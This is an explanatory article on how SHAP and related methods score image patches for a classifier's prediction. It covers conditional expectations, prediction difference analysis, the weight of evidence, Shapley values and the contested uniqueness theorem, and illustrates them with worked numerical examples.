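# Feature importance from conditional expectations in image classifiers, and how SHAP unifies explanation methods

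## What it means to score the parts of an image

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a number for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". Feature attribution explains one of those numbers by dividing the picture into parts and scoring each part by how much it raised or lowered the number. One of the most widely used methods is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP's scores on how much the classifier's expected output, or one's best guess at the number, changes when one learns what a given part of the picture looks like.

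### The classifier and its output

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, from the Stanford course by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), uses the example of an 800 by 600 pixel photograph, which comes to 1,440,000 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute one raw score for each label, or class. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Li and colleagues take raw scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 for three classes. The powers of e are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00.

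An explanation accounts for a single number, so we first have to pick a class. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) usually pick the class that the classifier ranks highest, but any class will do. We could just as well ask why the second class scored only 0.13. Once the class is fixed, the classifier is a function f, and f(x) is its output for the image x.

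In the simplest classifiers, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can be interpreted directly. A linear classifier for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels takes in 3,072 numbers. With ten classes it has 30,720 weights, one for each pairing of an input number with a class, and each class's raw score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A weight of 0.2 means that raising its input by one unit of brightness adds 0.2 to the class's score, whatever the rest of the image contains. Deep networks, which do far better on photographs, stack many layers with non-linear steps between them. A weight in a middle layer multiplies a quantity that already depends on many pixels, and the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) call such a network "a highly complex non-linear function" in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, and say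 they developed their method because it is difficult to see how the network reaches a particular classification.

Researchers in medical imaging often plot the weights of a linear classifier as a map of important regions, but that map is the same for every patient. It is a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A local explanation concerns one prediction on one input, such as the diagnosis of an individual patient. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes local explanation as the more active area of research. SHAP scores for an image are local. The upper left corner may matter a great deal in a photograph where it shows a bird's head and hardly at all in one where it shows sky. Averaging scores by position over many photographs therefore makes little sense unless the pictures line up, as brain scans or centred digits roughly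 do.

### Features, scores and heat maps

A feature is a part of the input that gets its own score. The smallest possible feature is a single pixel, which means 480,000 scores for the 800 by 600 photograph. A patch is a small rectangular block of pixels scored as one feature, and using 10 by 10 patches reduces the number of scores to 4,800. Some networks, such as the Vision Transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), already take an image as a sequence of patches. A superpixel is an irregular region of similar neighbouring pixels, so its border tends to follow the outline of something in the picture, such as a beak or a wheel.

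The size of the parts affects what we can learn from their scores. Zintgraf and colleagues slid square windows of different sizes over photographs and measured how the output changed when they removed the pixels under each one. They were surprised that removing even a single pixel had a measurable effect, but at that size they could make little sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it. Very large windows gave blurry results. The researchers chose 10 by 10 pixels for ordinary photographs based on how readable the results were, not on any property of the network.

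An attribution score is the signed number that a method gives a feature for one prediction. It is positive if the feature raised f(x) and negative if the feature lowered it. Colouring each feature by its score, commonly red for positive and blue for negative, gives a heat map of the picture. Zintgraf and colleagues show one for a photograph of a cockatoo that the network GoogLeNet labelled correctly. The bird's face is red, but parts of its body are blue, even though nothing about a cockatoo's body is evidence against its being a cockatoo. The researchers think the network most likely used those parts as evidence for the runner-up class, white wolf. Because the scores describe the classifier, an accurate heat map will look odd where the classifier behaves oddly.

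### Probability, odds and log-odds

After choosing a class, we still have to choose a scale for the classifier's output. If the classifier assigns probability p to the class, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.54 | 1.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

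Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of a loan applicant whose probability of default rises from 10 to 20 percent when the lender learns one more fact. The odds grow by a factor of 2.25, and the fact is worth 0.81 on the log-odds scale. (Zintgraf and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which would make it 1.17.)

Probability and log-odds disagree most near certainty. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.04 to the probability, the same as going from 0.50 to 0.54, but the first step adds 1.65 to the log-odds and the second only 0.16. Classifiers' top probabilities often fall in that upper range. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95, reports that scores computed on probabilities are compressed there. The audit explains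 the log-odds instead, a standard option in the SHAP software. Its models are not image classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to any confident classifier.

A third candidate is the raw score before softmax. Practitioners call raw scores "logits", but "logit" also means log-odds, and with more than two classes these are different numbers. The log-odds of a class equal its raw score minus the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each other class's raw score. For the class at 0.87 above, that is 5.1 − ln(24.5 + 0.18), or 1.89. The probability and the log-odds depend on the scores of the other classes, but the raw score does not. Zintgraf and colleagues used a photograph of elephants for which the top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The heat maps for the three raw scores looked much alike. Those for the three probabilities differed, and showed that the ears mattered for telling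 the classes apart.

Researchers still disagree about which of these to explain. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that most methods of its kind use raw scores, and that the resulting maps can highlight regions belonging to other classes. For Grad-CAM, a method that builds heat maps from gradients (rates of change of the output), the paper proves that the probability map is a weighted sum of differences between the target class's raw-score map and the map of each other class. A region that supports another class as strongly as the target adds nothing to the difference between their two maps. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also favours probabilities, because training compares them with the correct labels and raw scores are only an intermediate step. That seems a good argument for taking the other classes into account,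 but it is not a reason to prefer probability to log-odds, since each can be calculated from the other.

The same paper tested the logarithm of the probability and reported, with few exceptions, no noticeable difference in the maps. At a single point, taking the logarithm multiplies every gradient by the same factor, so the pattern stays the same. SHAP compares outputs that may lie far apart, so a nonlinear change of scale can change the pattern. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), moving from log-odds to probability changed the order of the most important features.

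### Expected output, with and without a piece of knowledge

An expectation is an average weighted by how often each case occurs. Suppose a classifier gives each of 10,000 images of handwritten digits a probability of being a "3", and these probabilities average 0.10. If X is an image drawn at random from this collection, the expectation of the classifier's output, E[f(X)], is 0.10. This is also the best guess of the output for someone who knows only that the image came from the collection.

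Suppose one pixel is lit in 2,000 of the images, and the output averages 0.25 over those images. This average is the conditional expectation of the output given that the pixel is lit. The other 8,000 images must average 0.0625 for the overall average to be 0.10. Learning that the pixel is lit therefore raises the expected output by 0.15, and learning that it is dark lowers it by 0.0375, so a dark pixel can also have a nonzero score.

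In general, let S be a set of features and x_S the content of the image x at those features. E[f(X) | x_S] is the average classifier output over images that agree with x on the features in S. This is the average over all images when S is empty, 0.10 in the example, and f(x) when S contains every feature.

The choice of scale also affects averages, though less obviously. Sudjianto and Burakov consider a case where the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, so their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, and the log-odds of 0.74 are only 1.05. Suppose now that half the images in a set are split evenly between log-odds of 0 and 4, and the other half all have log-odds of 2. The average log-odds are again 2, and the average probability is 0.81. If revealing another patch rules out every image with log-odds of 0 or 4, the expected log-odds stay at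 2 and the patch gets a score of zero on that scale, but the expected probability rises from 0.81 to 0.88.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derive a general version for simple statistical models with two independent, normally distributed features. When both features equal their averages and the average log-odds are above zero, both features score zero on log-odds but above zero on probability. As in the small example, this happens because knowing a feature removes uncertainty, which by itself shifts the average on a curved scale. In other cases, switching scales can reverse the sign of a feature's score or change which feature matters most. They conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation. At the least, a heat map is hard to interpret unless its maker states which output the scores divide up.

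### The output with a part missing

The counting method soon runs out of matching images. If each additional fixed pixel halves the number of matches, the 2,000 images fall to about one after eleven more pixels, and a standard digit image has 784. We also cannot run the classifier on the fixed pixels alone, because f is defined only for complete images and has no value for, say, a photograph without the patch at the top left.

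*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) explains why one cannot simply remove part of an image when using a convolutional network, long the standard design for images. These networks slide small filters across a continuous grid, so every position needs a value, and whatever fills the removed part is itself an input. When scattered squares in a photograph of a flatworm were blacked out, the convolutional network ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle. That label fits the black squares but reveals very little about how the network used the parts of the worm underneath. With Vision Transformers, one can drop patches from the sequence and run the network on the rest. On the same photograph, a network of this type kept its original label or gave a reasonable alternative. Even so, the output with patches dropped need not equal the conditional expectation.

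For most classifiers, the person doing the explaining has to construct "the output without this patch". This construction is usually called the value function, v(S), and it is the output credited to the classifier when only the features in the set S are known. According to Covert and colleagues, v(S) should equal f(x) when S contains all the features, and it should not depend on the content of the features left out, so two images that agree on S get the same v(S). The second condition is easy to break, for instance by blurring a patch, which leaves some of the patch's content in the picture.

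Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the conditional expectation E[f(X) | x_S]. In the digit example, when the pixel is lit, v is 0.10 for the empty set and 0.25 for the set containing only that pixel. Other methods replace the features outside S with a fixed colour or with material from other pictures. Each choice gives a different v, and so different scores for the same network and photograph. For any v, the effect of adding feature i to the set S is v(S with i) − v(S). This difference usually depends on which features S already contains, and SHAP averages it over all the subsets.

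The letter v comes from game theory, where v(S) is what a group S of players can earn together. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the whole group's earnings among its members. Lipovetsky and Conklin applied the rule to the inputs of regression models in 2001, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended this kind of scoring to classifiers of any type in 2009 and 2010. Lundberg and Lee named the approach SHAP in 2017 and argued that six existing explanation methods share one form.

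## Scoring one patch at a time by the classifier's expected output

There are two cheap ways to score a patch with conditional expectations. We can begin with no knowledge of the picture, learn what one patch looks like, and see how far the expected output moves. Or we can begin with the whole picture, forget one patch, and see how far the expected output drops. For patch i of image x, the two scores are:

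- patch-only score: E[f(X) | x_i] − E[f(X)]
- removal score: f(x) − E[f(X) | x_−i]

Here x_−i is the image content outside patch i. In terms of the value function v, the patch-only score is v(i alone) − v(nothing), and the removal score is v(everything) − v(everything but i). Computing either score requires only two values of v.

In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) call the patch-only score the pure effect and the removal score the full effect. They illustrate the difference with the function x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, whose three inputs are independent and average zero. If we know only x1, every other term averages to zero, so the patch-only score is x1. Removing x1 also removes the products that contain it, so its removal score is x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. When all three inputs equal 1, the output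 is 5 above its average, but the patch-only scores add up to 3 and the removal scores to 8.

Correlation between features makes the two scores differ more. Fumagalli and colleagues tried a similar function with four features, the last of which had no effect on the output. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, all four patch-only scores were about equally high and the removal scores were small. Calculating from their function with every feature equal to 1 gives patch-only scores of 6.5 for the first feature and 6.4 for the irrelevant one, and removal scores of 0.14 and 0. Parts of a photograph are also correlated. A patch of water can have a high patch-only score for "duck" because ducks are often on water, even if the classifier ignores water. A patch of the duck's plumage can have a low removal score because it can be predicted from the plumage around it.

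### Why matching images run out

In the digit example, we found the lit pixel's patch-only score of 0.15 by averaging over matching images. This does not work for larger patches, because matches are too rare. A 10 by 10 patch of a colour photograph contains 300 numbers, and unless the patch is blank, we are unlikely to find a second copy of it in any collection of photographs.

Matching works even less well for the removal score, which requires images that agree with x at every pixel outside the patch. Usually the only such image is x itself, so the estimate of E[f(X) | x_−i] is f(x) and every patch scores zero.

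So we have to make up the missing content. The removal score requires filling in 100 pixels of a 224 by 224 image given the other 50,076. The patch-only score requires filling in the 50,076 given the 100, which is much harder. One shortcut is to paste the patch into many other photographs and average the outputs, but this average can include combinations that never occur, such as a duck's head in the middle of a kitchen. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) describes the same drawback for ordinary tables of data.

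### Prediction difference analysis

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko introduced prediction difference analysis in 2008, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*. It computes a removal score for one feature at a time. They proposed three ways of finding the output without a feature. Marking the feature as "unknown" works for only a few types of classifier. Retraining the classifier without the feature is hopeless for a deep network with thousands of patches to score. That leaves averaging over the values the feature might have had:

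p(c | x_−i) = Σ_a p(a | x_−i) · p(c | x_−i, a)

Here c is the class, a runs over the possible values of feature i, and p(a | x_−i) is the probability of the value a given the rest of the input. Because that probability is hard to model, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko replaced it with p(a), the share of all examples in which feature i has the value a. This is marginal removal, which treats the feature as independent of the others.

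Pixels are far from independent. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a red pixel is very unlikely to appear in a clear blue sky, however common red may be elsewhere. In their 2017 version of the method, Zintgraf and colleagues remove whole patches and draw the replacements from a model of what usually goes with the surrounding pixels. The procedure is as follows:

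1. Place a window of k by k pixels on the image, inside a larger window of l by l pixels.
2. Draw new content for the inner window from the model, given the pixels in the border between the two windows.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the probability of the class. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are S probabilities, and average them.
4. Compare this average with the probability for the original image, and add the resulting score to every pixel in the inner window.
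5. Slide the windows along by one pixel and start again. Once they have covered the whole image, divide each pixel's total by the number of inner windows that contained it.

The usual settings were k = 10, l = 14 and S = 10. The border then contains 96 pixels, or 288 numbers, from which the model predicts the 300 in the patch. The model is a multivariate normal distribution, with a mean for each number in the larger window and a covariance for each pair. For the 2016 version, Zintgraf and colleagues estimated these from about 25,000 patches of photographs. They used one model for all positions, assuming that a pixel relates to its neighbours in the same way wherever it is.

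If u is the inner content and w the border, the draws for u centre on μ_u + Σ_uw Σ_ww⁻¹ (w − μ_w), where μ denotes averages and Σ covariances. The typical fill is therefore a weighted sum of the border pixels plus a constant, which can continue a sky or a gradual shadow but will not produce an eye.

A pixel well inside the image lies in 100 overlapping windows, and its final score is the average of their removal scores. Averaging makes the map smooth, but a 224 by 224 image has 46,225 window positions, so the map requires 462,250 runs of the classifier, 10 for each position.

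With conditional sampling, a patch gets a high score only if the classifier depends on it and its content is hard to guess from the border. Zintgraf and colleagues regard the second condition as an advantage, because a predictable patch is redundant. But it makes a pale area on the map ambiguous, because the classifier may ignore that part of the picture, or the fill may closely resemble the original patch.

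### Weight of evidence

Step 4 requires a way to compare two probabilities. Both the 2008 and 2017 versions use the weight of evidence, which is the change in the log-odds to base 2:

WE_i = log2(odds(c | x)) − log2(odds(c | x_−i))

Suppose the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and an average of 0.6 over the altered images. The odds fall from 9 to 1.5, so the patch's score is log2(9) − log2(1.5), or about 2.58. Each unit is a doubling of the odds, and here the patch made them six times as high. A negative score means that the classifier is more confident in the class without the patch.

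The method averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If half the fills give 0.3 and half give 0.9, their average is 0.6 and the score is 2.58. Averaging the log-odds of the fills instead would give a score of 2.20. So the weight of evidence differs from the removal score for a classifier that outputs log-odds, although the two usually have the same sign.

A probability of 1 has infinite odds. To avoid this, the method replaces each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. With 10,000 examples and ten classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.9991, and its base-2 log-odds are 10.1.

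### The experiments of 2016 and 2017

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the 16-layer VGG network, three convolutional networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Newer designs have since overtaken all three. With ten samples per window, one image took 20 minutes on AlexNet, 30 on GoogLeNet and 70 on VGG. The 2016 version used 20 samples per window and took half an hour, one hour and five hours, respectively. The researchers settled on ten because they saw no significant difference with more.

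To compare conditional with marginal sampling, they ran GoogLeNet on photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone. For marginal sampling, they filled each window with content from the same position in other photographs. The conditional maps concentrated more on the object, while the marginal maps gave high scores to pixels that were easy to guess from their neighbours. They used conditional sampling from then on. However, they compared the maps by eye, and a tighter map is not necessarily more accurate, since conditional fills lower the scores of predictable areas however the classifier uses them.

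Window size changed both the sharpness of the map and which pixels it highlighted. With single-pixel windows on AlexNet, the top 5 percent of pixels traced the outline of the object, whereas a map of the network's gradients highlighted the object itself. This may well be because pixels on an outline are the hardest to predict from their neighbours. The maps for larger windows were not averages of the single-pixel maps, so the effect of removing a patch is not just the sum of the effects of removing each of its pixels separately.

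The maps showed differences between networks. For a photograph of a hot-air balloon, AlexNet relied more on the sky, while VGG relied heavily on the basket. VGG's second-ranked label was "parachute", and the researchers presume that it had learned to distinguish balloons from parachutes by the square basket.

Zintgraf and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans of 100 patients with HIV and 70 healthy people. The classifier was a logistic regression, which is linear on the log-odds scale, and it was right 69.3 percent of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50. Each scan took about half an hour with k = 3 and l = 7. The resulting maps were less scattered than a plot of the classifier's weights, and they differed from patient to patient. We would expect differences between patients even from a much simpler method. In a linear classifier, marginal removal of one feature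 gives its weight times the gap between the patient's value and the average, which varies between patients. Zintgraf and colleagues did not claim the maps were medically valid, and the classifier was wrong too often to support that claim.

### Faster versions

Running the classifier takes most of the time. Zhou and Kainz (2018) report in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* that each photograph required about 500,000 altered images, which they fed to the network in 3,136 batches. The VGG network took 3.3 seconds per batch on their graphics processor, or 172 minutes in total.

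Zhou and Kainz cut the computation by a factor of ten by running the classifier once per window, with the average fill in the window. This replaces the average of the outputs with the output for the average fill. The two are equal for a linear function, and Zhou and Kainz argue that they are close for a convolutional network. Linear layers preserve averages, and the non-linear steps between them nearly do if their inputs vary little from one fill to the next. The final softmax turns averaged raw scores into a rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities, which approximates the ordinary mean. They tested the shortcut with AlexNet on 200 images, using one window position and comparing against 500 random fills. The error was close to zero for more than half the images.

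The new maps were also cleaner. For a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, the original method gave its highest scores to a stretch of wall, but the faster one did not. When Zhou and Kainz replaced the exact average with the average of ten random fills, the wall got high scores again. They concluded that the small number of samples caused most of the difference, and showed that a single window's score fluctuates a lot when there are few samples. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that ten samples were enough, at least for fine detail. They also tried an even faster method that needs only one gradient for the whole image, but found its maps too noisy.

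Zhou and Kainz object that a normal distribution is a poor model of natural images and that a narrow border leaves out the wider scene. Their method has the same weakness because it takes its average fill from the same distribution. Other researchers kept the removal score but changed what they removed or how they filled the gap. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removes image regions at several scales. *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) treats covering a patch with a fixed colour and filling it using a generative network as two cases of the same analysis.

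### When either patch is enough

A better fill does not help when two patches carry the same evidence. Suppose patches A and B each appear in half of all images, independently. The classifier's output is 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. The average output is 0.7, since three images in four contain A, B or both. Our image contains both, so the difference to explain is 0.2. The table also gives the scores for a classifier whose output is 0.9 only when both patches are present.

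| Output is 0.9 if the image has | Difference to explain | Patch-only score of A and of B | Removal score of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.2 | 0.2 each | 0 each |
| both A and B | 0.6 | 0.2 each | 0.4 each |

In the first row, removing A or B alone changes nothing because the other patch is still there. A heat map of the removal scores would be blank, although the classifier uses only these two patches. The patch-only scores do pick out A and B, but each gets the whole 0.2, which makes 0.4 in total. In the second row, the patch-only scores instead add up to too little, and the removal scores to too much.

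Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the same kind of example against the 2008 method, which Kononenko had helped to devise. If either value in "1 OR 1" is hidden, you can still tell that the result is 1, so by this reasoning both values are irrelevant. A window large enough to cover both A and B would reveal the 0.2, but only if the two patches were close together. The interaction measure that Blücher and colleagues added to prediction difference analysis works for any two sets of features that do not overlap, but someone still has to choose which sets to test.

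Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, looked for this problem in real networks. They removed a zebra's head or part of its body from a photograph of two zebras. Across five networks and three such removals, the probability of "zebra" never changed by more than 0.01.

Some of that is due to the choice of scale. Without the head, VGG's probability fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9995, but that tiny drop is a weight of evidence of about 2.3, close to the 2.58 in the worked example. ResNet, however, became very slightly more confident without the head, and no change of scale can turn that into evidence for "zebra". Gu and Tresp repeated the test on raw scores and found that the problem persisted in some networks, including ResNet. Zhou and Kainz found something similar with a picture of a husky. The network's strongest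 evidence was usually the dog's ears and nose, but in a rotated copy with one ear hidden, the eye became evidence instead.

Gu and Tresp instead show the classifier one patch at a time, cropped out and enlarged to the full input size. They subtract the output for this crop from f(x), treat the difference as the contribution of all the other patches, and divide it equally among them. A patch's score is the sum of its shares. For a classifier that outputs the largest of three inputs, here 1, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whereas removing one input at a time would give three zeros. The method needs no random fills and moves the window five pixels at a time, which reduced the time for VGG from 87 minutes to 43 seconds. In a test on 1,000 images, covering the method's highest-scoring spot lowered the log-odds more than covering the highest-scoring spot from prediction difference analysis.

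The sizes of these scores mean very little, however. With n patches, the sum of shares equals the output for the patch alone, divided by n − 1, plus a constant that is the same for every patch. The method therefore ranks patches in the same order as their patch-only scores, as Gu and Tresp note. If we add 98 irrelevant patches to the either-patch example and use exact expectations instead of enlarged crops, A and B score 0.198 each, and every irrelevant patch scores 0.196. With no other patches, A and B score zero, just as they do under removal. Using enlarged crops adds another difficulty, because the classifier has to recognise things at an unfamiliar size and position. Gu and Tresp consider the method unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects such as handwritten digits.

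One can also build a classifier that avoids the problem. In *PatchNet*, Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues (2017) trained a network to judge small patches separately and average the results. On photographs of skin lesions, with patches 21 pixels wide, it told melanoma from benign lesions with 75.3 percent accuracy, against 74.2 percent for a standard network that saw the whole image. Because the output is a plain average, what one patch adds does not depend on the others, and for independent patches that do not overlap, the patch-only and removal scores are the same. However, the network cannot use the arrangement of the parts, and it tends to make more errors with smaller patches.

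In an existing classifier that combines its patches, patch A has no single effect on the output. In the either-patch example, learning that A is present adds 0.2 to the expected output if B is unknown, and nothing if we have already seen B. The Shapley value averages these two increases, giving 0.1 for each patch, and the two values add up to the total increase of 0.2.

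## Averaging a patch's effect over all subsets: Shapley and SHAP values

When a patch's effect depends on which patches are already revealed, we can reveal them one at a time in a random order and record how much v changes as each appears. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in v when that patch is revealed, taken over all orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

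### From random orders to the formula

Fisher's *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* works through an invented medical case with three facts in place of patches. An analyst gives a health worker a 0.10 probability of having COVID-19 before learning any of these facts. The probability is 0.98 after the analyst learns that she has no cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a nasal swab. With only one fact, it would be 0.05 (no cough), 0.20 (fever) or 0.96 (swab). With two, it would be 0.15 (no cough and fever), 0.93 (no cough and swab) or 0.99 (fever and swab). The table shows how much each fact changes the probability in each of the six orders in which the analyst could learn them.

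| Order | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough, fever, swab | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| cough, swab, fever | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| fever, cough, swab | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| fever, swab, cough | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| swab, cough, fever | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| swab, fever, cough | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Average | −0.033 | 0.072 | 0.842 |

Each row adds up to 0.88 because every order starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.98. The averages therefore also add up to 0.88, apart from rounding.

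The change from learning about the fever depends on which facts came before it, but not on the order in which they came. We can therefore group the orders by the set S of features that precede feature i. With M features in total, there are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. Dividing by the M! possible orders gives the weight of S:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

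The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. For the fever, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains just one of the other two facts, and 1/3 when S contains both.

The term for the empty set is the patch-only score, and the term for the set of all other patches is the removal score. Each has a weight of 0!(M − 1)!/M!, or 1/M. The subsets of each intermediate size also have a combined weight of 1/M. With 100 patches, the patch-only score has 1 percent of the total weight, the same as the roughly 5 × 10²⁸ subsets of 50 other patches combined.

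Giving every subset the same weight produces a different score, the Banzhaf value, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists among the alternatives. In the medical case, the Banzhaf values are −0.035, 0.07 and 0.84. They add up to 0.875, slightly less than the 0.88 we wanted to explain.

In the either-patch example, v is 0.7 with nothing known and 0.9 for every other subset, so each patch gets the 0.1 we found earlier. For the classifier that needs both patches, v is 0.3 with nothing known, 0.5 with one patch and 0.9 with both. Each patch gets 0.3, the average of 0.2 and 0.4, and the two scores add up to the full difference of 0.6.

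Adding 98 irrelevant patches to the either-patch example leaves A and B at 0.1 each, since A still comes before B in half the orders. The irrelevant patches score zero. Gu and Tresp's method gave them 0.196 each, almost as much as it gave A and B.

### SHAP values as a path from the average output

The Shapley formula works with any v. SHAP values are the Shapley values for v(S) = E[f(X) | x_S]. Lundberg and Lee picture the explanation as a path along a number line, with some steps going up and others going down. The path starts at the average output E[f(X)], moves to E[f(X) | x_1] when we learn the first feature, then to E[f(X) | x_1, x_2], and so on until it reaches f(x).

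Every order gives a path with the same two endpoints. If the classifier is linear and the features are independent, each feature's step is also the same in every order. Otherwise, the size of a step can depend on when we take it. A feature's SHAP value is the average of its steps over all the paths.

### Three properties and Theorem 1

Lundberg and Lee justify this average by the properties it has. They mark each feature of the input with a number x'_i, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing, and state three requirements:

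- **Local accuracy:** f(x) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i x'_i, where φ_0 is v(nothing). The starting value and the scores add up to the classifier's output.
- **Missingness:** if x'_i = 0, then φ_i = 0. A feature that is missing from the original input gets no score.
- **Consistency:** if v'(S with i) − v'(S) ≥ v(S with i) − v(S) for every S, then φ_i(v') ≥ φ_i(v). If we change the classifier so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset, its score must not fall.

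Missingness makes no difference for a complete photograph, where every patch is present. It does not apply to the patches we hide while calculating v.

Theorem 1 of their paper states that the Shapley value is the only scoring rule with all three properties. The theorem applies to rules that assign scores for every v. For a single v, infinitely many sets of scores have the right total, and consistency excludes none of them because it only constrains how scores compare between two classifiers.

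The theorem adapts a result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young. Before Young, the usual justification for the Shapley value was a set of four axioms, which Covert and Lee (2022) set out in *Shapley values* as follows. The last column shows how the axioms relate to Theorem 1.

| Axiom | Statement | In Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | the scores add up to v(everything) − v(nothing) | local accuracy |
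| Symmetry | if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every S without i and j, then φ_i = φ_j | left out as redundant |
| Null player | if v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, then φ_i = 0 | replaced by consistency |
| Linearity | φ_i(av + bw) = aφ_i(v) + bφ_i(w) | replaced by consistency |

Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof that only one rule satisfies these four axioms. Any v, after subtracting v(nothing), is a weighted sum of simple blocks. The block for a set T is worth 1 if S contains all of T, and 0 otherwise. By the null-player axiom, features outside T get nothing from this block. By symmetry and efficiency, the features in T share the 1 equally. By linearity, each feature's value for v is the weighted sum of its shares from all the blocks.

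In the either-patch example, the blocks are 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.2 for the pair. Patch A gets its own 0.2 plus half of the pair's −0.2, for a total of 0.1. In Fumagalli and colleagues' function x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, each product is likewise split equally among its factors. When all three inputs equal 1, x1 and x2 each score 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, and x3 scores 1.33. These scores add up to 5, the function's value, but the patch-only scores and the removal scores did not.

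*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982; journal version 1985) replaces the null-player and linearity axioms with strong monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee call consistency. To recover the null-player axiom, Young starts with a game in which every group earns zero, so every player gets zero by symmetry and efficiency. A player who adds nothing in some other game has the same contributions there as in the zero game, so consistency requires the same score of zero. Young proves the rest by induction on the number of blocks, and linearity follows.

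### The missing symmetry condition

Young's theorem also requires symmetry, which consistency does not imply, although Lundberg and Lee argued that it does. If we always reveal patch A before patch B in the either-patch example, A gets 0.2 and B gets nothing, even though the two patches are interchangeable. These scores have the correct total and are consistent, because each score is a single difference v(S with i) − v(S), which cannot fall if all such differences rise or stay the same.

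Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample of this kind using the product of three features. Fisher shows that any weighted average of the orders also meets the conditions of Theorem 1, and traces the error to a step in the proof that assumes the features' names cannot affect their scores. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proves a corrected theorem that adds symmetry and applies both symmetry and consistency only to features present in the input. Sarpong and Commey's survey still states the theorem without symmetry.

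The formula printed in Theorem 1 has a separate mistake in its weights, which Lundberg and Lee corrected in an erratum. Van Batenburg gives an example with two present features and one missing feature, where the scores from the printed formula add up to 1 instead of 2.

Fisher also questions whether we should always want symmetry. A doctor usually examines an injured arm before ordering an X-ray. The examination can change the diagnosis a lot if it comes first, but hardly at all after the X-ray, so giving both orders equal weight understates what it contributes in practice. Patches of a photograph rarely have a natural order, since the classifier receives them all at once. Symmetry therefore seems a reasonable requirement for them, and the uniqueness result holds when we impose it.

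### Unique for a fixed v and a fixed set of features

The theorem takes v as given, so the scores are unique only once we choose how to fill in missing features. Sarpong and Commey consider the product x1x2 when both inputs equal 1. If we replace missing inputs with 0, each input gets a Shapley value of 0.5. If we replace a missing x1 with 1 and a missing x2 with 0, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1. Both sets of scores satisfy every axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result cannot justify using conditional expectations, because it does not cover the choice of v.

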